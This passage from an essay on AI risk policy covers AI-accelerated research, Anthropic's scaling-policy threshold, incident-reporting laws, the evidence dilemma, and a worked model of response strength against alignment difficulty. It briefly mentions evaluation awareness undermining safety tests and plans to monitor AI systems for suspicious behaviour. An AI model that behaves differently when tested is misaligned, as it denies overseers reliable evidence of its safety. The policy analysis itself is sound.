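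The calculation assumes that people respond no faster than before. Companies and test operators can act quickly. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute shut down its hacking exercise within an hour of noticing a problem. AI might also speed up safety research, but it is less clear that AI can speed up a treaty. Fortune (2026) reports that in June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that AI systems able to build their own successors "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

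Knowing that the pace is dangerous has not been enough to slow it. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry on September 12 to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. METR finished collecting its data about six weeks later, too soon to show whether the appeal had any effect. A company that slows down alone may simply lose its lead, much as one country banning CFCs by itself would have done little for the ozone layer.

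### Rules that act before the worst harm

Deciding on a response before a warning arrives can save much of the time that people spent arguing in the historical cases. Two American states have passed laws requiring AI developers to report serious incidents. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), California's SB 53 has required reports within 15 days since January 2026. New York will require large developers to report within 72 hours starting January 1, 2027. Both laws also require developers to publish safety frameworks.

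These deadlines help officials learn of an incident soon after the developer does, so they can't help with one the developer has missed, such as the January 2026 break-in that Anthropic found only in August. They also don't determine what officials should do with a report.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it will handle dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research that can apply before any incident. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic need only "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress to meet the threshold, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not because of what it had observed from current ones.

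Observation would have been slow, because a benchmark trend measures research already done. In its first filing, on October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. A week later it added that this had already happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations lean against that view. If those models had crossed it, Anthropic's decision came almost four months late, even with a rule that allows it to act on what it expects.

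The 1978 ban on CFC sprays is a good precedent for acting on a forecast. Molina and Rowland published their calculation, and other scientists sent up balloons to test it. But outsiders cannot test Anthropic's forecasts in the same way, because the company has withheld some of them and has not said which future models they are about.

It is also unclear how much will follow, and an early trigger gains time only if someone has committed to a sufficient response. Anthropic says it is still "evaluating the implications". The policy includes plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for suspicious behavior by employees and AI systems, and test alignment more systematically. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

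### The evidence dilemma

Every rule of this kind involves the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe in the *International AI Safety Report*. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for better evidence may act too late.

The right moment depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose unnecessary action costs *C*, failing to act when action is needed costs *H*, and the probability that action is needed is *p*. Acting is better when the expected cost of waiting, *pH*, is greater than the expected cost of acting needlessly, (1 − *p*)*C*. That happens when

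p > C / (C + H)

If acting needlessly and failing to act are equally harmful, policymakers should wait until the danger is more likely than not. If failing to act is 20 times as harmful, they should act once the probability passes 1 in 21, or about 5%. Much of the disagreement about AI policy is therefore about how much harm each mistake would do. Someone who thinks early rules would entrench bad methods for decades will put *C*, the harm from acting needlessly, much higher than someone who thinks governments could easily repeal them.

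Policymakers can partly avoid the dilemma by making *C* smaller, for example with measures that expire unless somebody renews them. They can also require evidence of safety from the developer, as American drug law did when Frances Kelsey blocked thalidomide without knowing that it caused birth defects. Requiring evidence works only if the tests can reveal the danger, which evaluation awareness makes less certain.

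### How the response changes the odds

Premises 3 and 4 together raise the risk when people respond weakly in the situations that need a strong response. To see by how much, suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, with the following chances of catastrophic failure.

| | Strong response | Weak response |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | 1% | 10% |
| Alignment is hard | 20% | 80% |

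A strong response lowers the risk by 9 percentage points if alignment is easy and by 60 if it is hard. Let *e* be the chance of a strong response in the easy case and *h* the chance in the hard case. Averaging the two cases gives

risk of failure = 45% − 4.5% × e − 30% × h

In each row of the next table, the overall chance of a strong response is 50%. Only the match between response and difficulty changes.

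| How the warning signs behave | Strong response if easy | Strong response if hard | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally clear in both cases | 50% | 50% | 28% |
| Weaker when alignment is hard | 80% | 20% | 35% |
| Stronger when alignment is hard | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The risk rises from 28% to 35% if harder problems give fewer signs, and falls to 20% if they give more, as with most poisons and with the growth of debt before 2008. An average that ignored the connection between difficulty and response would hide this difference.

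These numbers are illustrative, but other choices give the same pattern as long as a strong response helps more when alignment is hard. Whether people respond strongly at all matters even more. In this example, the risk is 10.5% if they always do and 45% if they never do. A rule that takes effect without waiting for alarming signs would help most in the hard case, where those signs may be missing. It would also lead to unnecessary restrictions in the easy case, and these could do harm, as the 1976 swine flu vaccinations did.
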